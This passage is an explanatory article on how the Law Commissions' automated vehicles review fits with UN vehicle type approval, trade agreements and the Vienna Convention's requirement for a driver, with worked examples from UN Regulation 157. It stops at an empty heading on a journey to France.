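# The Law Commissions' automated vehicles review and international vehicle law: UN type approval, the Vienna Convention and British authorisation

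## The review and the UN system of vehicle approval

Between 2018 and 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend law reforms, reviewed how Britain should regulate automated vehicles. These vehicles can drive themselves for at least part of a journey without a person controlling or monitoring them. Parliament acted on the review in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Commissions first had to work out how much of this regulation Britain could decide for itself.

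Rules on how manufacturers build vehicles are largely international. Countries agree standards for brakes, lamps and tyres through the United Nations and accept each other's certificates. Rules on how people drive are largely national, despite two international conventions on road traffic. Of the 56 countries that the UN vehicle standards covered in 2020, for example, 46 drove on the right and ten on the left. The two sets of rules can be kept separate for a conventional car, because the car is a product and the driver is a person. In an automated vehicle, the software that keeps it in its lane is equipment but also does the driving. An engineer can test the software against a technical standard, but somebody also has to decide whether its driving is acceptable on British roads and who answers for a collision. This raises the question of whether Britain must let the vehicle drive itself if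 an authority in another country has certified the equipment.

### The review and its terms

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a UK government unit, asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission for the review in 2018. Their preliminary paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2018), was published on 8 November and covered safety, civil and criminal liability, and the adaptation of road rules. Neither Commission had previously had to recommend law for circumstances that mostly did not yet exist. They planned a series of consultations over three years because they worried that regulating too early could stifle innovation and regulating too late could jeopardise safety. Their second paper, in October 2019, covered driverless passenger services. The third, *Automated Vehicles* (2020), was published on 18 December. It proposed a complete regulatory system and examined the UN rules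 on vehicles in detail in its sixth chapter. The final document, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), made 75 recommendations and reached Parliament and the Scottish Parliament in January 2022.

Some of the vocabulary comes from engineering. The dynamic driving task is steering, accelerating, braking, and watching and responding to the road. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform that whole task on a sustained basis. An automated feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed or weather, in which it is designed to work. The Commissions' main worked example was the Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), which steers and controls speed on motorway-type roads. The UN standard for it, Regulation 157, came into force on 22 January 2021. When an ALKS needs a human to take over, it issues a transition demand, which is an alert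 to the person in the driving seat.

The Commissions coined the legal terms used here. Authorisation is the British decision that a vehicle may legally drive itself. While an authorised feature drives, the person in the driving seat is a user-in-charge, who is not responsible for the driving but must be fit to take over. According to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, a user-in-charge could not, for example, be prosecuted for speeding or running a red light, but would still have duties such as carrying insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. The company that put the vehicle forward for authorisation, the Authorised Self-Driving Entity (ASDE), would be responsible for how it drives.

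The United Nations also treats vehicles and driving separately. Its Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle treaties now extend well beyond Europe, handles both subjects through two forums. WP.29 writes the vehicle regulations. According to the United Nations' *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), it administers three agreements, two on the certification of new vehicles and one on the periodic inspection of vehicles in use. WP.1 is responsible for the road traffic conventions, including the rule that a moving vehicle must have a driver.

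### How type approval works

The most important treaty here is the 1958 Agreement, which the UK ratified in 1963 and the parties last revised in 2017. It is meant to lower technical barriers to trade in vehicles as much as to protect people. By late 2020 it had 54 parties, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, and 157 UN Regulations. The United States and China are not parties. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator spot-checks them once they are on sale.

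A new UN Regulation needs a four-fifths majority of the parties present and voting in the administrative committee. The UN Secretary-General then notifies every party, and the regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them object within six months. In 2020 the European Union controlled 25 of the 54 votes, enough to block any proposal. Britain used to apply most UN standards through EU law, but has applied them directly since January 2021.

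Type approval is official certification, before sale, that a type of vehicle, system or part meets the requirements of a regulation. Under the revised Agreement (United Nations, 2016), a manufacturer submits a product to the approval authority of a country that applies the regulation. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, tests the product. The authority also checks that the factory has arrangements to keep later production identical to the approved sample, a requirement called conformity of production. If satisfied, the authority issues the approval, and the manufacturer then certifies that each item it puts on the market matches the approved type.

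The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission used a headlamp to illustrate the difference between component and system approval. A parts maker such as Bosch can apply for component approval for a lamp without naming the car it will go into, and the authority assesses the lamp's colour and brightness. If Ford installs that lamp in one of its cars, Ford also needs system approval for the lighting installation, which covers where the lamps sit and how their electrics operate. Only the company that assembles the whole vehicle can apply for system approval.

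A system approval applies only to one vehicle type, and each regulation defines "type" for its own purposes. Under the braking regulation, cars of one type have the same maximum mass, distribution of that mass along the axles and maximum speed. The steering regulation defines type by the steering control, the transmission, the steered wheels and the energy source.

An ALKS is a system in this sense. The car maker has to install it in a vehicle and submit the two together, and the approval covers only vehicles that do not differ in "features which significantly influence the performances of ALKS". The Commissions pointed out that the regulation does not identify those features. Treating automated driving this way makes engineering sense, since the same software will behave differently on a heavier car with other brakes. But it is awkward for a firm that writes driving software and wants to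 fit it to other companies' cars, because the firm cannot obtain the UN approval in its own name. In response, the Commissions proposed in 2020 a national route open to developers as well as car makers.

Whole-vehicle approval consists mostly of gathering approvals that already exist. Under the EU procedure, which applied in Britain until the end of 2020, a car maker typically shows about 70 component and system approvals under UN Regulations, plus a few for matters that only the EU regulates, and submits a production sample. The authority checks that each part matches the specification in its certificate, rather than testing the car as a whole. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British industry body, estimated in 2016 that the process took six to 18 months and cost £350,000 to £500,000. The UN has begun to develop its own whole-vehicle approval, but Britain now requires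 a separate GB whole vehicle approval before it will register a car.

Manufacturers choose which country's authority to use. Parts makers tend to use one near their base, and the Commissions heard that car makers' choices tend to depend on history, geography, cost and availability. The UK's authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), has done the technical work on approvals for which Swedish or Dutch authorities then issued the EU certificate. This matters little for a headlamp, because its brightness is the same in every country. But driving differs from place to place, and the authority that approves an ALKS need not have any particular knowledge of British roads.

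### What the 1958 Agreement requires of Britain

Once Britain applies a UN Regulation, Article 3(2) obliges it to accept approvals from every other party "for the placement in their markets", without demanding further testing, documentation, certification or marking. The Commissions took "placement" to mean sale or supply. They contrasted this with the EU's main regulation on vehicle approval, which also forbids member states to impede the "entry into service" of compliant products. That regulation defines entry into service as first use for the product's intended purpose.

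Intended purpose is a hard test to apply. A manufacturer may intend a tyre for speeds of up to 200 km/h, but no country need change its speed limit as a result. It is less clear what follows when a manufacturer intends an automated feature to let the driver watch a screen. Under EU law, it was arguable that a member state must permit this. The 1958 Agreement does not refer to intended purpose, so on the Commissions' reading Britain could allow the sale of a car with an approved ALKS and still decide what the person in the driving seat may do.

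Some of the treaty's wording counts against that reading. The preamble describes meeting the regulations as enough for vehicles "to be used" in the parties' territories. Article 3(1) treats approved products as conforming to the relevant part of national legislation, and does not limit this to sale. Article 4 permits a country to ban the "sale and use" of products that do not conform, and it would be odd to mention use there if countries could ban the use of conforming products anyway.

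Still, the Commissions' conclusion does not depend on the narrowest meaning of "placement". Even if Britain must let people use the approved car as well as buy it, the "relevant part" of national legislation is naturally the part that deals with the same technical matter, here the construction and performance of the lane-keeping equipment. Rules about who is the driver in law, or who faces prosecution after a crash, deal with a different matter. Nothing in the 1958 Agreement establishes that if the equipment meets the standard, the person behind the wheel may stop watching the road.

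Article 4 offers a limited safeguard against products that do not conform to the approved type or the regulation. A country that finds such products must tell the authority that issued the approval, which must ensure that the fault is corrected. If the fault is technical, other countries may prohibit sale and use in the meantime, after considering the effect on safety. If the product still does not conform after three months (six, if nobody objects to an extension), the issuing country must suspend or withdraw the approval. The Commissions summarised the power as covering products that fail to conform "or present a serious risk", but Article 4 does not cover a dangerous product that conforms to both the approved type and the regulation.

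### What the Agreement leaves to Britain

The Commissions contrast these duties with several freedoms, all of which a country can use without giving reasons. Under Article 1, a party may notify its disagreement with a new UN Regulation, which then never applies to it, or it may delay the starting date. It may stop applying a regulation on one year's notice, but must keep accepting approvals during that year. Subject to any transitional provisions, it need not accept approvals under superseded versions of a regulation. If a new technology is incompatible with an existing regulation, the administrative committee can authorise one country to grant an exemption approval, which any other country may decline to recognise. EU member states cannot decline once the European Commission has accepted the exemption.

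The right to keep national rules alongside the UN ones was more important for the review. Article 1 requires a party to accept UN approvals as an alternative to the corresponding national legislation, but leaves it free to retain that legislation. Britain may therefore admit vehicles without UN approval on whatever conditions it chooses, but it may not impose those technical conditions on a product that has UN approval.

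EU law had allowed a member state to grant national approval only to vehicles produced in small numbers. For cars, the limit was 100 a year until September 2020 and 250 after that. In 2018 the Commissions therefore proposed a national safety scheme only for small series and for modifications to vehicles already registered. By the time of the 2020 paper, the UK had left the EU and the transition period had two weeks left. The Commissions dropped the restriction and proposed a general scheme in which a manufacturer could choose between international and national approval. The change covered only Great Britain. Northern Ireland, which the review did not address, still follows the EU's approval rules.

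### How trade agreements narrow the choice

The UK can refuse to apply a UN Regulation without giving reasons, but this freedom is less useful because the UK has promised its trading partners that it will give them reasons. The Commissions recognised this and assumed that the government would continue to apply every UN Regulation, including those on automation, except in rare cases where it refused or delayed one.

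Their chief example was the agreement with South Korea, signed in 2019. Once the UN adopts a regulation, each side must open its market, as soon as practicable, to the other's products that comply with it. A side can refuse only by showing, with "substantiated reasons based on scientific or technical information", that the regulation is ineffective or inappropriate for protecting road safety, the environment or public health. The two governments have since negotiated an upgraded agreement. Chapters not listed for upgrade keep their existing form, according to the UK government's *UK-Republic of Korea Free Trade Agreement* (2025), which describes no changes to vehicle standards under trade in goods. The government's guidance for traders, *Trade with South Korea*, distinguishes the existing agreement from a new one that is not yet in force. The duty to justify a refusal therefore still appears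 to apply.

The agreement with Japan is looser in one respect, because Britain must adopt a new UN Regulation only where the two countries agree that it does not "significantly diverge" from a draft they developed together and submitted to WP.29. According to the Commissions, this limits the duty to regulations that British officials helped to draft. But for the agreement's first ten years, if either side fails to apply or stops applying a UN Regulation on an agreed list, the other may suspend equivalent trade concessions.

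The UK and the EU were still negotiating when the Commissions finished their text, so the Commissions could only guess at the result from the EU's agreement with Japan. The two sides reached a deal, the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement, on 24 December 2020, six days after the paper came out. Its Annex 11, *Motor Vehicles and Equipment and Parts Thereof*, requires each side to "systematically consider" adopting new UN Regulations, but does not oblige Britain to adopt every one. Neither side may introduce or keep technical rules that depart from UN Regulations in the areas those regulations cover, or will imminently cover, unless it has substantiated reasons for thinking the UN standard ineffective or inappropriate. A side that does diverge must justify itself on request and review the divergence regularly, preferably at least every five years.

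This affects the idea of a parallel national route. In 2020 the UN had regulated only one narrow kind of automated driving, so a British technical standard for another kind, such as driving on city streets, would not have diverged from any UN Regulation. As UN Regulations cover more kinds of automated driving, more of any separate British standard will need a justification that the 1958 Agreement alone would not require.

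Article 5(5) of the annex bears even more directly on the Commissions' argument. In the areas the UN Regulations cover, it forbids technical regulations and conformity assessment procedures that restrict the "importation and putting into service" of UN-approved products, unless the UN Regulations explicitly provide for them. "Putting into service" looks very similar to the EU's "entry into service", the wider duty that the Commissions had just noted was missing from the 1958 Agreement. This raises the question of whether a British authorisation requirement breaches Article 5(5).

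British authorisation probably does not conflict with the duty to accept UN approvals, so long as it decides legal responsibility. The annex borrows definitions from the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which treats a technical regulation as a rule about a product's characteristics. A decision that the human remains the driver is hard to describe as such a rule, and a car whose automated lane keeping system (ALKS) lacks authorisation can still be imported, sold and driven manually. This argument weakens the more authorisation resembles a second examination of the equipment, because Article 6 separately bars further testing of any requirement that the UN certificate covers.

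The annex to the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement gives countries more power to act against dangerous products than the 1958 Agreement does. A country may restrict the sale, registration or entry into service of vehicles that present a serious risk to health or safety, even if they conform to their approval. It may also refuse a product with a new technology that it has not yet regulated, but only if it can show reasonable grounds to believe that the technology creates a risk.

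So far nobody seems to have tested these limits. The *Minutes of the second meeting of the Working Group on Motor Vehicles* (EU-UK Working Group on Motor Vehicles, 2025) record that Britain aims to align with UNECE requirements for automated vehicles and that its approval scheme relies mainly on UN Regulations for harmonisation. The *Minutes of the third meeting of the Working Group on Motor Vehicles* (EU-UK Working Group on Motor Vehicles and Parts, 2026) report no specific problems of market access under the annex. The British side also described a presumption of alignment with the EU in key areas such as emissions and general safety, partly to keep rules in Great Britain and Northern Ireland from diverging. On automation, both delegations prioritised cooperation through the UNECE, while noting that some areas of implementation are within the competence of the EU's member states. That remark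 concerns the EU's internal division of powers and does not interpret the annex, but it suggests that even within the EU, common vehicle approval leaves some decisions about automated driving to each country.

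## What the UN regulations on automated driving require

Britain's reliance on a foreign approval should depend partly on what the foreign authority checked. Two UN Regulations cover systems that perform the whole driving task. Regulation 157, which WP.29 adopted in June 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS) and states many of its requirements as distances, times and speeds. Regulation 185, which WP.29 adopted in June 2026, covers a much wider range of automated driving and relies mainly on the manufacturer's evidence that the system is safe.

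### Regulation 157 as adopted in 2020

The first version of Regulation 157 covered systems for use on highways at up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules. Motorway traffic seldom moves that slowly except in jams, so this version was in effect a standard for driving in them.

The person in the driving seat must wear a seat belt and stay available to take over. As the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explained in their 2020 paper, the system uses eye and head recognition to check on this person and must immediately give a distinctive warning if they are unavailable.

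Three kinds of event lead to a transition demand. The system may reach a planned limit, such as the motorway exit, part of it may fail, or it may meet something unplanned but likely. The regulation's examples of unplanned events are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, a missing lane marking and a load falling from a truck. When the demand begins, the car clears films, emails and the like from its built-in screen and alerts the driver with lights, sounds or vibrations. The driver then has at least ten seconds to take over, in which a car at 60 km/h covers about 167 metres. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it slows to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on and stays there until somebody takes control. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

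The regulation's general rule is that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any other collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. In this first version, the system could not leave its lane, so it had to avoid collisions by braking.

### Two worked examples

In the regulation's formula, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, the minimum following distance in good weather is the car's speed in metres per second multiplied by a required time gap. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the required gap is 1.6 seconds, so the minimum distance is 26.7 metres. Britain's Highway Code advises human drivers to leave at least two seconds on fast roads, which would be 33.3 metres at the same speed. A system can therefore meet the UN minimum while following more closely than the Code advises.

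A second formula, in paragraph 5.2.5.2, determines when the system must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in. It uses the time to collision, meaning the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

time to collision > relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

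The duty applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Suppose the ALKS car is travelling at 60 km/h and a van moves in front of it at 24 km/h. The relative speed is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. This is in effect the distance the car gains on the van if it takes 0.35 seconds to react (3.5 metres) and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match (8.3 metres). The system must therefore avoid a van that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but this paragraph of the regulation does not require it to avoid one that cuts in 10 metres ahead.

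An authority can test requirements like these in the same way wherever it is based. Other requirements leave more to judgement. The regulation sets no minimum following distance for wet or icy roads and requires only that the vehicle adapt its speed to the conditions. For fog, the manufacturer describes its own strategy to the approval authority. The manufacturer also decides how the system will distinguish a plastic bag, which it can drive over, from a breeze block or an injured motorcyclist. The approval tests include an object in the lane but need not include a variety of objects.

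For situations without a specific rule, the system should reduce risks at least as far as "a competent and careful human driver" could. But the regulation also states that this "may not be fully achieved". The Commissions gave the example of a pedestrian, only partly visible to the system, walking in front of a car in the neighbouring lane. A careful driver would easily recognise the pedestrian as a person, but an automated system might not.

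### Traffic rules in the country of operation

Paragraph 5.1.2 requires the system to obey the traffic rules on driving in the country where it is operating. The approval form lists the countries for which the manufacturer has declared that the system complies, with a yes or no for each and a space for restrictions.

The Commissions doubted that this was much of a check. The regulation does not require a manufacturer to list the traffic laws of each of the 56 countries then covered, explain how it has interpreted them or show how the system will obey each one. The manufacturer must submit safety documents, but these may not cover traffic laws that serve accountability rather than safety, such as the duty to stop after an accident. The car must complete a road test without breaking any traffic rules, but one test in one country is enough. Britain could therefore receive a car that a foreign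 authority had tested only on its own roads, on the basis of a "yes" from officials who might know nothing about British traffic law.

A separate UN regulation on driver assistance is worded more cautiously. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, acknowledges that full compliance with traffic rules might not be achievable because the rules are so complex and vary so much between countries. This matters less for driver assistance, because the driver remains responsible.

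In August 2020 the UK government's call for evidence on ALKS gave three examples of how a system might break British rules while the driver was not watching the road.

In one scenario, a police officer notices the car's faulty brake light, pulls in behind it and switches on flashing blue lights. A driver who fails to stop commits an offence. The system cannot pull over, but it could issue a transition demand if it detected the police car. The regulation does not expressly require rear-facing sensors. Mercedes-Benz replied that its system, Drive Pilot, had microphones as well as cameras for detecting emergency vehicles. The UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, later agreed that an ALKS should in principle detect approaching emergency vehicles, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

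In another example, a motorcyclist is filtering between lanes of slow traffic when the car knocks them into the road. British law requires the driver to stop. The regulation requires an ALKS to stop after a collision that it can detect, but does not specify which collisions it must be able to detect. Existing data recorders respond to sharp deceleration, so a glancing blow against something as light as a motorcycle may not trigger them. The consultancy Reed Mobility expected systems to solve this by combining proximity sensors with measurements of the car's own movement.

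Finally, a sign on a gantry above the motorway shows a temporary limit of 30 mph (about 48 km/h). A system that can drive at 60 km/h could break this limit. The regulation sets detection ranges ahead and to the sides, but not upwards. This gap is probably the easiest to close, because EU law was already due to require new vehicles to have speed assistance that reads road signs.

The replies suggested that a good ALKS could cope with all three situations, but not that every approved ALKS would. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) argued that the person in the driving seat should handle whatever the system could not. It wanted the Highway Code to make that person responsible for "remaining vigilant to extraordinary external conditions", and expected them to feel even a gentle collision. But someone who has to look out for police cars is still monitoring the road, and it is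 hard to describe a car that needs monitoring as driving itself. In their 2022 report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission concluded that a user-in-charge should not have to respond to events unless the system issued a transition demand.

### The dispute over automatic listing

The call for evidence also asked whether cars with an approved ALKS should count as self-driving in British law. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 required the Secretary of State to list vehicles that could safely drive themselves, at least some of the time, without anyone controlling them or needing to monitor them. At the time, listing affected only civil claims, by requiring the insurer to compensate victims of an accident that a listed vehicle caused while driving itself. But the Commissions had proposed using the same test to decide whether the person in the driving seat could be prosecuted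 for the driving.

The government proposed to test whether the system controlled all the steering and speed, and whether it could drive safely without monitoring. To pass the second test, the system had to obey traffic rules, avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid, show other road users reasonable consideration, avoid putting itself in a position to cause a collision and recognise when it was outside its operational design domain. Officials matched these criteria to paragraphs of Regulation 157 and provisionally concluded that ALKS passed, although a rule that a system must obey the law is poor evidence that it will. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, objected that officials had simply put the criteria in a table beside requirements they had already selected as relevant.

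The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, an insurers' research centre, opposed listing. They found that ALKS clearly met only two of the 12 requirements for safe automated driving that the insurance industry had published in 2019, those on limiting the system to suitable locations and on how automation starts. They regarded ALKS as an extension of driver assistance. The insurers had a financial interest in a strict test because they would have had to pay for crashes under the 2018 Act, but their point that ALKS relied on the driver to maintain safety was similar to what the SMMT had itself said about emergency vehicles.

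The SMMT nevertheless wanted Britain to list every approved ALKS without further checks, because manufacturers design these systems for a global market and separate national rules would fragment it. That is a good reason to agree on common sensors and braking distances, but it does not show that a system meeting the common standard can do without a human monitor, particularly when the standard allows a system to fall short of a competent and careful driver in some situations.

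The Commissions were concerned that the Secretary of State's list might refer only to UN Regulations, so that every vehicle approved under a listed regulation would automatically be classed as self-driving. They argued that if the law excused the human from criminal liability, Britain would need another effective way to regulate how the vehicle drove. They proposed that Britain decide on each system itself, so that some ALKS might qualify and others might not, and that a company with a presence in Britain answer for the driving.

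In April 2021 the Department for Transport announced that vehicles with ALKS could count as self-driving if they had GB type approval and there was no evidence to challenge their ability to drive themselves. This was less than the automatic listing the SMMT wanted, but it put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted the system. The list the government published a year later contained no vehicles, and no ALKS vehicle appears to have been added since.

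### How Regulation 157 has changed

The negotiators had limited the first version to passenger cars to finish on time. A proposal to add goods vehicles, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), included a braking requirement of 5 m/s² for buses and heavier lorries. The regulation now covers heavy vehicles too. A larger revision came into force on 4 January 2023, according to the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157*. It raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed systems to change lanes. At 130 km/h a car travels about 361 metres during a ten-second transition period, more than twice as far as at the original limit.

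WP.29 has since tightened the rules on lane changes in a supplement adopted in June 2025 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). The system may make ordinary lane changes only on roads where it can assess and handle the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind. The heaviest buses and lorries may change only into a lane that has a speed limit for all vehicles.

These changes support the Commissions' concern about automatic listing. If a British list had simply referred to Regulation 157, it could have expanded to cover lorries, motorway speeds and lane changes without a new British decision on any of them.

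Manufacturers have brought few such systems to market. Germany approved Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021, but nobody could use it as a self-driving system in Britain.

### Regulation 185 on automated driving systems

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It applies to any system that can perform the whole dynamic driving task within its operational design domain, whether or not the system needs a person ready to take over. WP.29 also amended about 90 existing regulations, partly so that authorities could approve vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals.

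Writing a formula like the one for cutting in would be impractical for every situation on a city street. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the new rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The "competent and careful human driver" standard, which Regulation 157 used for situations without a specific rule, now applies generally. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes that driver's level of safety as the minimum for the system.

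The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the design of the driving system to the end of its use. Auditors check these procedures, which also affect suppliers and software developers. The manufacturer then submits a safety case for the particular driving system, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the vehicle will give way to pedestrians at crossings, explain how it detects them, and provide test results as evidence.

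The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, because each method can partly make up for the weaknesses of the others. Simulation can cover rare events, but only as well as the model represents them, so the manufacturer must show that its virtual tests are credible. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. These conditions include animals. One annex describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, although GRVA had yet to decide whether the term "other road user" should include animals. Some experts had asked whether including them would require a vehicle to respond to insects.

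Regulation 157 included little on how a system performs after approval, but Regulation 185 makes monitoring that performance a continuing duty. Each vehicle must record safety data. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit performance data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the events to report. It must also be possible to disable the automated driving remotely. The framework assumes that the software does not change its driving by learning in the vehicle, since the evidence in the safety case might then no longer apply.

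According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the system must also obey traffic rules, and the manufacturer must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. This is more demanding than the Regulation 157 form, which requires only a yes or no. The manufacturer can explain in a safety case how the vehicle will respond to a British police car or a gantry sign, and later reports may show that it breaks some rules. But the assessment still depends on how well the approval authority understands other countries' traffic rules. At a GRVA meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approvals. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval.

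That authority will also have to decide how much evidence is enough. GRVA is preparing guidance to help authorities interpret the requirements consistently, but WP.29 may not adopt it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The six-month period for objections to the regulation began with a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July 2026. Unless enough parties object to block it, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, possibly before the guidance is adopted. Until the regulation takes effect, it is legally a draft, and no authority can grant approval under it.

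### The parallel Global Technical Regulation

On the same day, WP.29 adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which contains largely the same technical requirements for automated driving systems. It falls under a different treaty, the 1998 Agreement, whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that these parties adopt regulations by consensus.

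A Global Technical Regulation is a model for national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American vehicle safety regulator, explains that each party is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that finds it cannot do so gives WP.29 written reasons. China is basing its national rules on the draft but adding more detailed provisions. Canada would let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

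No country issues UN type approvals under the Global Technical Regulation, so there is no certificate for other countries to recognise. Britain helped to sponsor the regulation, but a Chinese or American manufacturer would not gain the right to sell its vehicles in Britain by complying with it. To benefit from mutual recognition, the manufacturer would need an approval under Regulation 185 from an authority in a country that applies that regulation.

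## The road traffic conventions and the requirement for a driver

A UN approval certifies an automated driving system as equipment but does not settle whether the vehicle still needs a driver. That question falls under two older treaties, the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968.

### The two conventions and the UK

The conventions are meant to improve road safety and make it easier to drive across borders. The Vienna Convention sets common rules of the road and the conditions on which countries admit each other's vehicles and drivers. It builds on the Geneva Convention and replaces it between countries that belong to both.

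The UK was already a party to the Geneva Convention when it signed the Vienna Convention on 8 November 1968. It did not ratify the Vienna Convention until 28 March 2018, and the treaty took effect for the UK a year later, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (2018), the formal notice of ratification. The UK opted out of some provisions, including one on which side of the road a car may park. None of its reservations concerns Article 8 or 13, which contain the main rules on drivers.

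The Geneva Convention still applies between the UK and countries that have not joined the Vienna Convention, such as Ireland, Spain, Japan and the United States. France ratified the Vienna Convention in 1971, so the UK deals with its two nearest neighbours, Ireland and France, under different treaties.

### What the Vienna Convention expects of a driver

Under Article 8, every moving vehicle must have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control" it and must minimise any activity other than driving. Article 13 also requires, for example, that drivers be able to stop within the distance they can see ahead. Another article requires the driver to hold a licence. Read literally, these rules forbid a person from answering emails while an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) drives, and forbid a vehicle from moving with nobody in it.

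Under a 2016 amendment to Article 8 of the Vienna Convention, a driver assistance system that influences how a vehicle is driven counts as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international technical standards, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. In their first consultation paper, the Law Commissions regarded this as a clarification of the existing position. The amendment did not remove the need for a driver, and the parties to the Geneva Convention made no matching change.

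The convention defines a driver only as "any person who drives". The Commissions noted that WP.1, the UN forum responsible for the conventions, had until then taken this to mean a human. But they thought the convention set a low threshold for being a driver, since the role might include little more than turning the system on or off. On that reading, a user-in-charge could be the driver under the convention even though British law did not hold them responsible for the driving.

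The British government read the conventions even more generously. In the *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Road Traffic*, which accompanied the ratification, ministers took the view that neither convention prohibited the testing or use of automated vehicles, including those in which the "person driving" decides only whether to use the vehicle, when to travel and where to go. A taxi passenger makes the same decisions but is not able to control the taxi at all times. Many other parties to the conventions shared the government's conclusion, which carries some weight in interpreting a treaty, but the wording gave it little support where nobody was in the driving seat.

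### Article 34 bis

In September 2020, WP.1 agreed on an amendment that adds two definitions and Article 34 bis ("bis" marks an article inserted after Article 34). According to *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* (2021), in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch official treaty series, the formal proposers were Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland.

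The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) reproduces the text. Its definition of an automated driving system is close to the engineering one, but it calls the driving task "dynamic control", which expressly includes planning and signalling manoeuvres. A system that steers but relies on a human to watch the road does not meet this definition, so it remains subject to the 2016 rules on driver assistance.

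The main clause treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while the vehicle is using a qualifying system. It does not make the software or its manufacturer the driver, so each country still has to decide who takes on a driver's duties. It also does not mention the duties of control and attention in Articles 8 and 13. An empty vehicle has nobody in it to whom those duties could apply. It is less clear whether someone in the driving seat remains a driver who must minimise other activities.

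The word "while" limits the exemption to when the system is in use. Once a person takes over after a transition demand, the vehicle has an ordinary driver again. If nobody takes over, an ALKS is still in use as it brings the car to a stop, and the convention does not require a stationary car to have a driver.

The system must also meet two conditions. The first is that it must comply with domestic technical regulations and "any applicable international legal instrument" on vehicles, equipment and parts, the obvious one being the 1958 Agreement. Where no UN Regulation applies to a particular kind of automated driving, complying with domestic technical rules is enough.

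The other condition is that the system must comply with "domestic legislation governing operation". The amendment does not define this phrase, which could naturally be read to include rules on where a vehicle may drive itself, who may sit in the driving seat and who is liable for an offence.

A final sentence limits the effect of the article to the territory of the country whose technical regulations and operating legislation apply.

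### Whether Britain may add its own conditions

The Commissions inferred from these conditions that Britain could add its own requirements to international approval. The wording supports this inference. The article joins the two conditions with "and", so UN approval alone cannot satisfy the article. If it could, the reference to legislation on operation would have no purpose.

The government took a similar view in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*. It said that automated vehicles on UK roads would be subject to type approval and to "domestic rules on use", which the UK was free to define. It described the amendment as a means for each country to ensure, in a way that suits its own law, that somebody or something still fulfils a driver's duties.

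But the department added that the UK's rules on use must comply with its international obligations. Article 34 bis determines when a vehicle satisfies the Vienna Convention's requirement for a driver. It does not release Britain from the 1958 Agreement or its trade agreements, so Britain could not justify repeating the UN's tests just by calling them a rule on operation. The amendment shows that the parties expected national rules to apply alongside technical approval, but it does not define the boundary between technical rules and rules on operation.

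The memorandum is less convincing on what Britain had already done. The department said no new legislation was necessary because the UK was already regulating automated driving in line with the amendment. In October 2021, however, Britain had no authorisation scheme, only the 2018 Act on insurance claims. Britain could accept the amendment without new legislation, but to make much use of the freedom it offers, Britain needed rules on who was responsible when no human was driving.

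### A journey from Britain to France

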